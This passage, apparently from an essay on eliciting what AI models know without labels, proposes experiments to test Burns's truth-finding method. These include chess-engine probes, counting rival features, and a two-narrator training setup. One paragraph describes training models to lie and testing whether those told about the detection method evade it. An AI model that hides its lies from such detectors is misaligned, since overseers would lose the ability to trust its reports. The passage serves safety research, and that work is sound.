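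For developers who have some correct labels, Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee that bears on how much human input is enough:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4b + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

*N* is the number of correct labels, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *b* is how improbable the correct answers are under the pretrained model, measured in bits. If the model gives the full set of correct answers a probability of 1 in 1,024, *b* is 10.

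Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model gives each correct answer a 90% chance after seeing the earlier ones. Then *b* is about 152, and guaranteeing 90% accuracy with *δ* = 0.05 would take about 62,000 labels, far more than there are questions. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real methods may need very few labels. It does show that fewer labels are needed when the model gives the correct answers a higher probability. But it assumes that the labels come at random from the questions developers care about, so it doesn't cover labels on easy questions alone, which are usually the only ones people can supply.

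### What would settle it

Both sides first need to know how simply a model represents truth on questions that people can't answer. Christiano was interested in systems such as Go programs, which never learned from human sentences, and Burns said he was already working on problems of that kind. A chess engine would also work, because exhaustive computation has settled the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left, including many that strong players misjudge. Researchers could train linear probes on an engine's hidden states with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled positions, run a label-free search on the same states, and score all the methods on the misjudged positions. Engines are trained to predict who wins, so a better test would use a question they weren't trained on, such as whether a certain pawn will be captured within ten moves. If a few dozen labels are enough, and remain enough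 for stronger engines, sceptics should consider Burns's hypothesis more likely. If only a large network can extract the answer, Burns and Christiano should both consider it less likely.

Researchers could measure how many coherent rivals truth has in current models. They would run Burns's listing procedure on questions with known answers, count the features that achieve a loss as low as truth's, and repeat this on wider models. Finding fewer than ten at every size would support Burns. If the count kept climbing into the hundreds, that would support the objector, and developers would need a different way to narrow down the candidates.

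To find out whether a few bits of human input suffice, researchers could train a model to know things the labellers don't. The training text would come from two invented narrators, one who shares common human errors and one who is always right. The labels would cover only questions on which the narrators agree, plus a list of questions that the first narrator can't answer. If Burns's test then picked out the accurate narrator across many such models, Anthropic's division of labour would look much safer. If it failed, researchers could add labels on questions where the narrators disagree and count how many the method needs. Developers of a superhuman model may have none of those labels, so needing even a few would count against the plan.

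Whether the model is trying to mislead its developers affects every method described here, but both Burns and Canavan and colleagues left it out. An experiment could train models to lie about certain facts, explain the detection method to half of them, and then run Burns's classifiers, which look for signs that a speaker is tracking its own lies, on both halves. If the method caught only the uninformed liars, it could still elicit knowledge from models that are merely mistaken or poorly prompted, but it would be a bad main safeguard for a model that had read about it. If it caught both groups equally well, sceptics would lose one of their best reasons for keeping it in a minor role.

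The remaining question is **whether anyone would notice a failure**. To test this, researchers could give a team ten trained probes for one task, some that track the truth and some that track a more salient rival, and withhold all the correct answers. The team could read the outputs, run any consistency test and retrain the probes on other samples before naming the bad ones. The datasets of Canavan and colleagues already contain suitable rivals, including political leaning and a professor's opinion. If the team found nearly all the bad probes without rejecting many good ones, that would weaken the argument that label-free training signals fail silently, which is the main reason to distrust them. The experiment should also include a rival that the team itself believes, such as a popular misconception, because reading the answers would not expose it.
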